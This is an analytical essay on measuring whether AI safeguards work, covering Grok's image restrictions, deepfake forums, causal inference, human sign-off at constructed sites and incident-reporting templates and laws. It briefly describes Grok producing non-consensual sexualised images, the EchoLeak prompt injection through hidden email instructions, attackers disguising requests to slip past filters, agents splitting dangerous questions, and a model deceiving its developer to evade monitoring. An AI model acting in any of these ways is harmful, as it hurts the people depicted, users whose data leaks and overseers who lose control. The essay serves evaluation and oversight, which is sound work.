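The before-and-after figures come from AI Forensics, a European non-profit group. Bouchaud's *Grok Unleashed* found that 53% of 20,000 images Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% on 13 and 14 January, which gives a risk ratio of less than 0.19 per image. The group campaigns for stricter regulation, but that gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate an improvement.

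A fall this large is unlikely to be chance, but several other things changed between the two samples:

- Verified users accounted for 22% of images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, so the second sample comes from a different group of people.
- Interest had surged after Elon Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and may have been fading.
- French and British authorities had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

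The timing is also a problem because AI Forensics took its second sample at about the time of X's announcement, or just before it. X may have already switched on the new block, but the fall could also have come from the paywall or from changes X hadn't announced. The data cover only two short periods, which is too little to establish a trend, and there is no comparison group.

The measure is also limited because some people shown in minimal attire may have requested the images themselves. A share also doesn't show the total number of images, which had risen about fourteenfold within days. But Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, so the number of harmful ones on X probably fell too.

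Evidence from within the case helps identify the mechanism. Conger and colleagues found that after the second step, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. This is strong evidence of a block on particular content, because a drop in requests alone would be hard to reconcile with this pattern. It is weaker evidence about the earlier fall, which AI Forensics had measured by 14 January. Researchers could separate the effects of the block and the paywall by comparing verified users' images before and after the paywall, which would keep the type of user roughly constant.

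Some of the harm may have moved from X to Grok's own app and website, which the restrictions didn't cover. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that the app still generated pictures without a subscription. AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. AI Forensics gives no earlier figure, so this finding doesn't show whether people had switched from X.

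The block was also incomplete. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), Reuters investigations showed that Grok still sexualised people without their consent. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, later estimated how often this happened in public use. They collected about two million conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March, and were able to analyse 50,041 in which it had generated an image. A model flagged 2,643 of these, and a person confirmed that in 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the 50,041, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding users who presented themselves as the person in the picture reduces the share to 2.94%.

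The 3% figure doesn't show a further fall from 10%, because it uses a much narrower definition. Nobody has published a figure from before the restrictions that uses the same definition. Fontana and colleagues also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because X had removed them. The study shows that the abuse continued every week for more than a month. A fifth of the users involved made repeated requests and accounted for 56% of the cases. Some of them may have learned which requests the block missed.

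### Measuring where the harm goes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studies a related harm and includes the places users might move to. It examines two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for such images, shut down.

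They followed three other websites for 48 weeks. For each forum section devoted to fake sexual images, they built a *synthetic control*, an average of sections for other pornography, weighted to match the fake-image section before the events. Any gap that opened afterwards is the estimated effect. On one website, the fake-image section received about 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control.

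To check whether such a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis on sections that should not have been affected. The section expected to be affected diverged the most of the 27, which gives a p-value of 1/27, or 0.037. The forum 4chan had only ten sections to compare, so the p-value there could not have been lower than 0.1.

The cause of the increase is less certain. On the first website, the gap opened in mid-March, before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to a British one whose compliance deadline fell on 16 March. 4chan was offline for much of late April, which may also have contributed. Better image generators could also have increased posts in the fake-image sections without affecting the others. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these events, though they sometimes write that the law's passage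 caused the increases. It is safer to conclude that the law and the shutdown produced no lasting fall on these three websites. An evaluation of Grok's restrictions that covered only X could not have detected a similar shift to other services.

### Does a causal claim need both kinds of evidence?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in the health sciences normally requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects them. A measured difference alone may be due to confounding. Even a real mechanism may be too weak to matter, or another process may cancel it out. For example, officials who read every file may catch errors but also reject an equal number of correct recommendations.

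Critics reply that doctors have sometimes been right to act without knowing the mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply, decades before most doctors accepted that germs cause disease. More patients would have died if he had waited to learn the mechanism. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths, until a trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

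The heart drugs don't refute Russo and Williamson, who ask for evidence of a difference as well as evidence of a mechanism. Semmelweis is a harder case for their view. Their defenders can say that he had some evidence of a mechanism, because the doctors came to the ward from dissecting corpses and the midwives at a safer ward did not. But if evidence this rough is enough, the requirement is much weaker than it first appears.

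The thesis is probably too strong as a universal rule. If a hundred randomly chosen offices introduced sign-off and their wrongful decisions halved, that would be good evidence that sign-off worked there, even if nobody knew how. Deployment reports rarely provide evidence nearly that strong. They cover a few sites that chose their own safeguards, and often their own measures, so evidence of a mechanism is one of the few ways to rule out other explanations. Asking for both kinds of evidence is a sensible standard for such reports.

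Testing is also worthwhile when the explanations would lead to different spending decisions. A test with about 160 planted errors could help constructed site D choose between hiring more reviewers and adding a link to the documents.

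## When does a finding carry over to a different deployment?

Suppose tests like those proposed for constructed site D show that workload alone determines whether sign-off works. Based on the six constructed sites, sign-off would then have a risk ratio of 0.30 under a light workload and 1.00 under a heavy one. But most offices have both quiet and busy weeks, so a manager elsewhere can't simply adopt either number.

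### Recalculating an effect for a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call an effect *transportable* if researchers can calculate it for a new population from experiments in the old population and observations of both. In their first example, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, the result for New York is:

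P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and the star marks New York. The term do(x) means that someone assigns the treatment instead of letting people choose it. To estimate the outcome in New York without a second trial, the formula takes the outcome at each age from the Los Angeles trial and weights it by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

For sign-off, z is the reviewers' workload. If the AI deciding alone would be wrong equally often under both workloads, the calculation is simple:

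Risk ratio at the new site = 0.30 × share of light work + 1.00 × share of heavy work

A hypothetical site with 80% light work has a predicted ratio of 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.44, and one with 20% light work has a predicted ratio of 0.86. For every 100 wrongful decisions the AI would make alone, sign-off would prevent 56 at the mostly quiet site and 14 at the mostly busy one. With chance error in the two original ratios included, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.37 to 0.51 and 0.68 to 1.04. Both are far narrower than the prediction interval for the six sites, which doesn't use anything the manager knows about the new site.

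The simple version needs baseline risk to be equal in quiet and busy periods because Pearl and Bareinboim's formula averages rates of harm, not ratios. Equal baselines are plausible because reviewers' workload can't affect decisions the AI makes alone, but busy periods might also bring harder claims. The table shows what happens if the AI, working alone, gets 1% of claims wrong in quiet periods and 2% in busy ones.

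| Constructed site | Risk ratio with equal baselines | Risk ratio if the baseline doubles under heavy work |
|---|---|---|
| 80% light work | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 20% light work | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Both ratios move towards 1 because more of the harm now occurs when sign-off does nothing.

### What the calculation assumes

Pearl and Bareinboim observe that researchers like to list threats to their conclusions in public but make their assumptions in private. For the sign-off calculation, the main assumptions are:

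- At a given workload, sign-off has the same effect at the old and new sites, so no other difference between them matters.
- Workload itself changes the effect and isn't just a stand-in for something else.
- Sign-off doesn't change the workload.
- The original sites covered both workloads, and everyone draws the line between light and heavy in the same place.

Stand-ins can cause errors even when they predict the effect well in the original study. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that the researchers recorded language skills instead of age. If New Yorkers are the same ages as people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, the original result applies unchanged, and adjusting it for language skills would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting, but the recorded data could look the same in both cases. In the constructed example, an analyst who used sector as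 a stand-in for workload would predict a ratio of 0.30 for every insurer, even one whose reviewers handle 250 files a day.

Sign-off could also change the workload, because checking files takes time and a backlog may build up. If the share of light work falls from 80% to 50%, the ratio will be 0.65 instead of 0.44. The manager needs to know the share of light work with sign-off in place. Nobody can observe that before sign-off starts, but a short pilot could give an estimate.

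Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by drawing a diagram of the causal links and marking every variable that might arise differently in the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that the process behind it is the same in both. If an analyst has to mark everything, the old experiment is no help with the new population. The analyst has to decide what to mark using knowledge from outside the diagram.

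### Support factors

In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes three claims that people often confuse: a policy works somewhere, it works in general, and it will work for us. A good trial can establish that a policy works somewhere. Predicting that it will work for us also requires evidence about *support factors*, the conditions the policy needs to produce its effect.

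She writes the outcome for each individual u as:

Y(u) = a(u) + b(u)X(u) + W(u)

X is the policy, W covers causes that act separately from it, and a is the individual's starting point. The size of the policy's effect is b, which depends on the support factors. A trial estimates the average of b among its participants. Barring coincidence, that average will be the same elsewhere only if each combination of support factors is as common there as among the participants.

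Cartwright therefore thinks that policymakers should look for the mix of conditions in which the policy has the largest effect, rather than copy the mix in the original study. At the constructed site with 20% light work, each ten-percentage-point increase in that share would lower the risk ratio by 0.07, and the manager could weigh that reduction against the cost of more staff.

Her main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about feeding children and supplied extra food. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the decline to this and other nutrition programmes. A project in Bangladesh copied the design. Six years later, according to Save the Children UK, malnutrition was equally common inside and outside the project areas, although caregivers inside them knew more about caring for children.

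In Bangladesh, families often gave the project's food to the child and the child's usual portion to someone else. Many of the mothers also had little control over meals, because men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran the kitchen in shared households. So although the two projects handed out food and taught mothers in much the same way, in Bangladesh the child often got no extra food, and the mother being taught often didn't decide what the child ate.

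The term "human sign-off" could hide the same kind of difference. Two offices could both truthfully report that a person approves every decision, even if officials in one check each claim and officials in the other sign without looking.

*Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) reduces the requirements to two. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and some individuals in the new place must have a complete set of the support factors. If an office's reviewers have time and documents but its managers punish every rejection, the office may still lack a support factor.

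Cartwright's account gives no number, so it is less precise than the transport formula, but it addresses the harder problem of identifying which factors matter. The formula can adjust for workload only after someone has worked out that workload matters. In Bangladesh, an evaluator learned about the mothers-in-law from anthropological literature, not from trial data. For sign-off, watching officials work for a few hours might be just as informative.

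### Conditions that change with AI

Changing the AI model can change a safeguard's effect even if people use the safeguard as before. Suppose an older model wrongly decides 200 of 10,000 claims. At sign-off, officials correct 100 of these errors but wrongly overturn 20 good decisions, which leaves 120 errors and a risk ratio of 0.60. The office then switches to a better model that makes only 20 errors. If officials still correct half of the errors and overturn 20 good decisions, 30 errors remain and the ratio is 1.5. Sign-off now adds more errors than it removes, although the officials are no worse at checking.

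Technical safeguards can depend on the model too. A probe like the one in Anthropic's filter generally needs retraining when the model's internal activations change. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that developers can wrap around any model, which is an advantage when models change often. The guardrail monitors an AI system's actions and corrects risky ones. In simulated driving and e-commerce, it kept AI agents out of collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance. But it may not prevent the same amount of harm with every model, because some models take far fewer risky actions to begin with.

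Two sites may also use the same model in quite different systems. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that what an advanced model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the software around it. A result from a chatbot that only writes text may therefore be weak evidence about the same model with access to a payment system.

Attackers, unlike patients in a drug trial, look for ways around the safeguard. A filter might block 95% of attackers' requests in familiar wording but only 10% of those in a new disguise. If 2% of the requests use the disguise, 6.7% of all requests get through. Once half of them use it, 47.5% get through, even though the filter's two block rates haven't changed. An analyst who knew both rates could predict this with the transport formula, but the formula can't be applied to a disguise that nobody has tested,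 because its block rate is unknown.

Cartwright describes a similar worry among Chicago School economists, who argued that government policies can change the behaviour that made them look promising. A filter's published success rate has the same weakness, because publishing the rate, or just using the filter, gives attackers a reason to try something else.

When safeguards are layered, whether a finding carries over also depends on whether the layers fail on the same cases. According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), developers increasingly protect AI agents with several layers, such as narrow permissions, isolated test environments and content filters, and with human approval for irreversible actions. A filter and a human approver may miss different actions at one site but the same ones at another, for example if both rely there on the agent's own summary of its planned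 action. Evidence from the first site would then overstate how much protection the human approver adds at the second.

Redundant layers can also make it hard to notice when one of them is lost. *Masked Erosion* (2026) warns that when agents modify themselves, a test of their behaviour may miss the loss of a safeguard.

### When the users are AI agents

Many safeguards assume that the user is a person who gets tired, reads warnings and has limited time. *AI Safeguards as Affordance Modulation*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls this an *embedded population assumption*. The assumption specifies the combination of users and environment for which designers tuned the safeguard.

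The ICML paper builds on the sociologist Jenny Davis's account of *affordances*, the uses an object offers to particular people in particular circumstances. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) had already applied Davis's framework to a developer's safety policy. The ICML paper applies it to safeguards, which it divides into suppressive, frictional and allocative types that each typically fail in a different way. Plausible examples are, respectively, a filter that blocks an answer, a waiting period that makes misuse tedious, and an identity check that determines who gets access. The paper also proposes a condition under which a safeguard will keep working as its users change.

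The paper's boldest claim is that deploying AI agents "categorically violates" the assumption about human users on which current safeguards rest. The paper also says that treating a safeguard as a property of a model is a category error, because the safeguard's success depends on the relationship between models, agents and environments.

The argument is strongest for safeguards that work by adding friction. Suppose a warning page makes 60% of people with harmful requests give up but has no effect on software agents. The risk ratio is 0.46 if agents send 10% of the harmful requests and 0.82 if they send 70%. A developer who measured the effect only on people would have reported 0.40.

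But the claim is too broad if it covers every current safeguard. A spending limit of $100 stops a payment of $5,000 whether a person or an agent requests it. A filter that examines only the answer may also work the same way for both, though an agent could split a dangerous question into many harmless-looking ones more easily than a person could. Some of the layers in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* were built for agents. To show how much agents weaken a given safeguard, researchers would need to compare its effect on requests from people and from agents with similar aims.

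AI agents may not be a single population. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) argues that the same capacity can produce different behaviour depending on an agent's role, goal and partners. So a safeguard tuned to one company's shopping agents might fail with another's.

Li and Zhao (2026) make a related criticism in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. They object that developers train agents that move money and delete records with a method taken from chatbots, which is to teach the model to refuse unsafe requests. Their criticism is about agents as the system being controlled, while the embedded population assumption is about whoever is on the other side of the safeguard. A deployment can change in both ways at once, as when one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent.

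The idea of an embedded population assumption is most useful for checking, before reusing a result, whom the designers tuned the safeguard for and who uses it now. If the original study included no agents, reweighting its results cannot show whether the safeguard works for them.

### Recording context across sites

All of these methods require comparable information about conditions at different sites. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to collect it. In FRAME's founding white paper, *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) call the variety in how people use AI "user entropy" and propose to measure it instead of treating it as noise. They draw partly on realist evaluation.

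FRAME plans a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe what they did, including when they gave up or ignored the AI. Scripted chatbot sessions would cover the same tasks for comparison. A "metrics hub" would turn the records into six families of indicators, including measures of rework, over-reliance and early signs of harm.

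*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage procedure for such evaluations, starting with the concerns of people at a site and ending with continuous monitoring. In one example, a school worries that teachers and pupils will rely too much on a chatbot, so evaluators define over-reliance, choose behaviour that would reveal it, and watch for that behaviour while the chatbot is in use.

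The first stage is *context specification*. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) explains it in more detail. Evaluators interview staff and study documents, then write a "context brief" that lists who is involved, where decisions happen, what constraints people face, and which "linking mechanisms" might connect the AI's behaviour to outcomes.

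Their example brief describes a hypothetical railway operator that uses AI to rank job applicants. It notes that recruiters are short of time and tend to trust the top-ranked candidates. It also lists what is still unknown, including how often recruiters override the ranking, whether anyone records this, and whether they read the AI's summary before the application itself. A brief like this for each of the six constructed sign-off sites would probably have revealed the difference in document access before anyone calculated a risk ratio.

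So far these are proposals. Holmes and colleagues leave tests in real deployments to future work, and Schwartz and Waters say that FRAME has not yet settled the exact formulas for its indicators. In late November 2026, Virginia State University's *FRAME* page described the project's infrastructure and membership but listed no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

Even if the sandbox produced good results, someone would still have to show that panel members behave like employees with real caseloads, because the panel would work on stand-in tasks designed to avoid exposing them to harm. FRAME intends to describe how people use AI systems. To estimate a safeguard's effect, it would also have to run the same tasks with and without the safeguard, which its sandbox could probably do. Paying sponsors may choose the questions, although Schwartz and Waters say that sponsors have no control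 over methods or publication.

Other public projects are also at an early stage. NIST has published TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world outcomes of many kinds of AI system, and has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST cautions against assuming the programme's early scores predict performance across all real-world uses. The US General Services Administration (2026) lists an evaluation of its own AI trial as complete, with the note "Results coming soon".

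### How long evidence stays usable

A finding can stop applying at the site that produced it. Pearl and Bareinboim treat one place at two times as two populations, so using last year's result at the same site today requires the same kinds of assumptions as using a result from another site.

Findings stay useful for different lengths of time. The refusal rate that Anthropic measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 was of limited use eight months later, when the company was adjusting the biology filter on a newer model. Evidence about a spending limit might stay useful for years if the software that enforces the limit doesn't change.

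It makes more sense for a finding to expire when the conditions it depends on change. The final stage of CIRCLE involves checking whether controls still operate as intended and identifying who could spot a major shift in context. For human sign-off and filters, the following signs would call for a new estimate.

| What the finding depends on | Sign that it may have expired |
|---|---|
| How often the AI is wrong | A random sample of its recommendations shows a clearly different error rate |
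| How well reviewers check | They catch fewer planted errors or reject more correct recommendations |
| Working conditions | Workloads move outside the range in the original study |
| Who uses or attacks the system | Logs show many automated accounts or a new way around the filter |
| The other safeguards | Testing each layer separately shows that one no longer works |

A small regular test can detect a large drop in the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers caught 60% of planted errors in the original study, and an office now plants 50 errors every quarter. If the office treats 22 or fewer catches as a warning, it will get a false alarm in about 2% of tests. If the true catch rate has fallen to 40%, the test will detect this about three times in four. But the test would have missed the harm in the constructed example of a model change, where sign-off became harmful even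 though officials caught the same share of errors. An office therefore also needs to track how often the AI is wrong and how often reviewers overturn correct decisions.

One new incident usually doesn't show that a finding no longer holds. A filter that lets 5% of attacks through will have failures even when it works as well as before. A year without reported incidents doesn't show that the finding still holds either, since attackers may have succeeded unnoticed or lost interest.

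The reason a safeguard works often carries over to a new deployment even when the measured size of its effect doesn't. A risk ratio of 0.30 may not hold for the next model, but reviewers who can't see a claimant's documents will probably still miss errors that only the documents reveal. An office with old evidence can reasonably use it to decide which conditions to provide, such as access to documents, and then measure the size of the effect again.

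## What fields does a deployment report need?

An office can tell whether old evidence still applies only if somebody recorded the conditions that produced it. Most AI incident forms have little room for those conditions because their designers wanted to learn what went wrong, not how well a safeguard worked. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes seven dimensions of a reporting system's design, beginning with its policy goal. If the goal is to support causal claims about safeguards, the report should include any field that such a claim depends on.

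### A precedent from crime prevention

Criminologists already sort evidence in a similar way. In 2015 Shane Johnson, Kate Bowers and Nick Tilley, who had studied the car-park cameras two decades earlier, introduced EMMIE, a scale for judging reviews of crime-prevention research. The name stands for five topics:

- Effect: whether the measure reduces crime, and by how much.
- Mechanism: how it does so.
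- Moderators: the conditions that make the effect larger or smaller.
- Implementation: what it takes to put the measure into practice.
- Economics: what it costs and what it saves.

Raters score a review separately on each topic. A review of security cameras might pool dozens of careful studies and get top marks for effect but none for economics because it never mentions cost. A police chief with a limited budget would not see that gap in a single overall grade. The UK's College of Policing uses EMMIE in its online toolkit for police forces.

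EMMIE applies to finished reviews, so it can reveal missing information but not supply it. If nobody wrote down what the cameras cost, a reviewer ten years later probably can't find out. With the fields proposed here, each report covers the same five topics while the people who run the safeguard can still collect the facts.

### The proposed fields

The letters in the last column mark the minimum set of fields for each method: M for meta-analysis, R for realist synthesis and C for case-based reasoning.

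| Field | Claim that fails without it | Minimum for |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard: version, settings and place among other safeguards | This safeguard had the effect, not an earlier version or another layer | M, R, C |
| Intended mechanism, and the intermediate step it should produce | The safeguard worked in the way its designers intended | R |
| AI model, users and threat | The result applies to a system and a danger like ours | M, R, C |
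| Denominator: occasions on which the safeguard could have acted | The safeguard fails 5% of the time | M |
| Times it acted, and what followed | It prevented harm in these cases | R |
| Comparison condition | There was less harm than there would have been without it | M, C |
| Outcome, and how somebody found it independently of the safeguard | Less harm occurred, rather than less harm that anyone noticed | M, R, C |
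| Intermediate measures | The intended mechanism operated here | R |
| Working conditions | It will work elsewhere under the same conditions | R, C |
| Changes during the period | The safeguard caused the improvement, not a new model or new users | |
| Successes and near misses | The failures in the report are typical of its performance | |
| Costs, including any harm the safeguard causes | It is worth having | |
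| Reporter's interests | The organisation would have published the report whatever it showed | |
| Known, estimated or unknown, for every entry | Somebody measured this figure | M, R, C |

An analyst can still use a report that lacks the unmarked fields, but has to make assumptions in their place, for instance that the deployment used the same model throughout.

The denominator should count only the occasions when the safeguard was on and able to act, so Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats would be excluded. Each layer also needs its own denominator. If a filter examines 100,000 actions and sends 1,000 of them to a human approver, the approver's denominator is 1,000.

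Someone also has to look for harm without relying on the safeguard, because a filter's log doesn't include what the filter missed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. An operator who counted only the monitors' alerts could have missed those incidents.

The organisation should write down how the safeguard is meant to work before it sees any results. For example, if officials are supposed to compare each recommendation with the claimant's documents, they have to open those documents, and computer logs can show whether they do.

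The template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026 labels dates and amounts of harm as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". These labels would be just as useful for safeguards, because an explicit "unknown" distinguishes a safeguard that nobody checked from one that didn't exist. Most of the public accounts that Kumar and colleagues collected don't make this distinction.

### A completed report for one constructed site

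The next table fills in these fields with invented figures for site D, the fictional benefit agency with a risk ratio of 0.90. At this site, a rejection reverses the software's recommendation.

| Field | Entry for constructed site D | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | One official must approve each recommendation before it takes effect; rule unchanged throughout; claimants can appeal afterwards | Known |
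| Intended mechanism | The official opens the claimant's documents and compares them with the recommendation | Known |
| Model, users and threat | Version 4 of the supplier's benefits software; four officials; honest errors by the software, not attacks | Known |
| Denominator | 57,600 recommendations in 12 weeks, all of which went to an official | Known |
| Times it acted, and what followed | 576 rejections; in a random sample of 100, auditors found that 78 corrected an error and 22 created one | Rejections known, shares estimated |
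| Comparison condition | A neighbouring district with the same software, in the same weeks, where the AI decides alone; not assigned at random | Known |
| Outcome | Wrongful decisions: 45 of 900 sampled claims here and 50 of 900 in the other district; auditors used the claimants' documents and did not know which district a claim came from | Estimated |
| Intermediate measures | About two minutes per recommendation; no documents opened, because the approval screen has no link to them | Known |
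| Working conditions | 240 files per official per day; managers' response to rejections not recorded | Workload known, managers' response unknown |
| Changes during the period | Software update in week 9, on the same day in both districts | Known |
| Successes and near misses | About 449 wrong recommendations stopped | Estimated |
| Costs | 1,920 hours of officials' time; about 127 right recommendations reversed | Hours known, reversals estimated |
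| Reporter's interests | The office that bought the software wrote the report; a separate audit office checked the claims | Known |

The entries on mechanism show, before anyone calculates an effect, that the designers expected officials to open the documents but the approval screen gives them no way to do so. Most of the sampled rejections were still correct, perhaps because some recommendations contradict themselves and an official can reject them without the documents. A realist reviewer would want to ask the officials whether this happens and how their managers respond to rejections.

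The report also allows two estimates of how many wrongful decisions sign-off prevented. The first compares the districts' error rates, which were 5.0% with sign-off and 5.6% without it. Over 57,600 decisions, that is about 320 fewer wrongful ones. But the 95% interval runs from 870 more to 1,510 fewer, so we can't tell from this comparison whether sign-off helped.

The audit of rejections gives a much more precise estimate. If 78% of the 576 rejections corrected an error and 22% created one, sign-off prevented about 449 wrongful decisions and caused about 127. The net benefit is 322, with an interval of roughly 230 to 420. Auditors learned more from 100 rejections than from 1,800 claims because officials had left nearly all the sampled claims at site D unchanged.

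However, the audit of rejections measures only what the rejections changed. The comparison between districts also captures any benefit from staff preparing claims more carefully because a named person will sign them, so an agency that wants to know the total effect of sign-off still needs that comparison.

A report also needs a field for the staff time a safeguard takes. The four officials spent about six hours on sign-off for each wrongful decision they prevented on balance, and they caught only about 14% of the software's estimated 3,200 errors. The agency can weigh that against the price of adding a link to the documents, which might help the officials catch far more errors in the same time.

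### What existing templates record

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for the OECD. They started from 88 criteria in four existing sources, including an incident database and a portal for product recalls. They chose ten because these appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 to fill gaps.

Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: the title, a description, the AI's relation to the incident, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The AI system's name and version are optional. No criterion covers the safeguards that were already in place. A report could record human sign-off in the field for the system's level of autonomy, which has a "human-in-the-loop" option. That option would apply to constructed sites A and D alike, although officials at A have the documents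 and 15 times as long to read them.

In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose that mandatory reports include "existing safeguards and policies". Their work for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, draws on AI databases and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. They would also require reports of near misses, partly because these could show what prevented the harm.

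Dixon and Frase define one of their components, "exposed population size", as an estimate of how many people or organisations the incident harmed. Despite its name, it doesn't provide a denominator. If an AI system wrongly rejects 40 of 10,000 applicants, the exposed population size is 40, and a reader can't calculate the failure rate without also knowing the total number of applicants.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what an incident report should contain from what developers should keep for investigators. The report would include the exact model and system version, the agent's tools, and the non-sensitive parts of its activity log. The developer would keep complete logs, including the outputs of filters and other guardrails, and a record of changes to the system.

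Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. Instructions hidden in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts describe the attack but not exactly how it got past the defences. Ezell and colleagues explain that full logs and a record of the repair would help investigators find the cause and judge the remaining risk. But investigators could only learn how often the repaired defence stops such emails if they also had a count of the attempts.

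The table compares these proposals with the template of Sidhu and colleagues.

| Field | Perset and colleagues (OECD) | Dixon and Frase (CSET) | Ezell and colleagues | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards | None; optional field for actions taken | Yes | Guardrail outputs in logs | One optional free-text box |
| How the safeguard should work | No | No | No | No |
| Model version | Optional | In system and model cards | Yes | Mandatory |
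| Denominator | No; broad bands for the scale of use | No | No, though full logs could supply one | No |
| Comparison without the safeguard | No | No | No | No |
| Working conditions | Level of autonomy only | Weak governance and misuse, as causes | The agent's tools and task | Organisational context, as a possible cause |
| Changes over time | Date of first occurrence | Start and end dates | Change logs, kept for investigators | Start, detection and end dates |
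| Near misses | Within "hazards" | Yes | Framework also covers hazards | No separate option |
| Reporter | Role, affiliation and relation to the incident | Name, where relevant | No | Role and affiliation |
| Degree of certainty | No | No | No | For dates and amounts of harm |

None of the four has a field for how the safeguard should work or for a comparison without it. This is understandable, since a single incident rarely comes with a comparison group. But even full compliance with any of them would not produce the data needed to calculate a risk ratio.

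Sidhu and colleagues' separate guidelines for monitoring AI systems come closest. They recommend that organisations record the number of false alarms and missed detections, and log every change to a safety layer with its date. An organisation that followed them would have much of the safeguard information that the reporting template leaves to one optional box.

The European Commission published a draft template for high-risk AI systems in September 2025 and another for the most capable general-purpose models on 4 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues say that reporters identify the product and its software version, describe what went wrong, suggest a likely cause, and leave the root cause for a final report. Their description doesn't make clear which details belong to which template. Both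 templates are for serious incidents, so neither covers the ordinary weeks in which a safeguard works.

### Which reports the law requires

The table summarises the main duties to report AI incidents under these laws as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay | Applies since August 2025 |
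| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies on paper since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies since January 2026 |
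| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours | Due to apply from January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's *Article 73*, which covers high-risk systems, has a start date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union passed an amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, that postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and public benefits, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only the chapter with those rules, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear whether any provider has to file an Article 73 report yet.

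Article 73 would produce a selective record. The duty to report begins when a provider establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so authorities may never hear of an incident if the provider sees no such link. But under the article, until providers inform the authorities, they may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the causes. That should preserve evidence about any safeguard that failed.

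California's law covers some events in which nobody is harmed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's legislature originally based its definition on much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later adopted California's. Developers who comply with these laws will reveal some failed controls, but the laws don't require them to report how often the same controls succeed.

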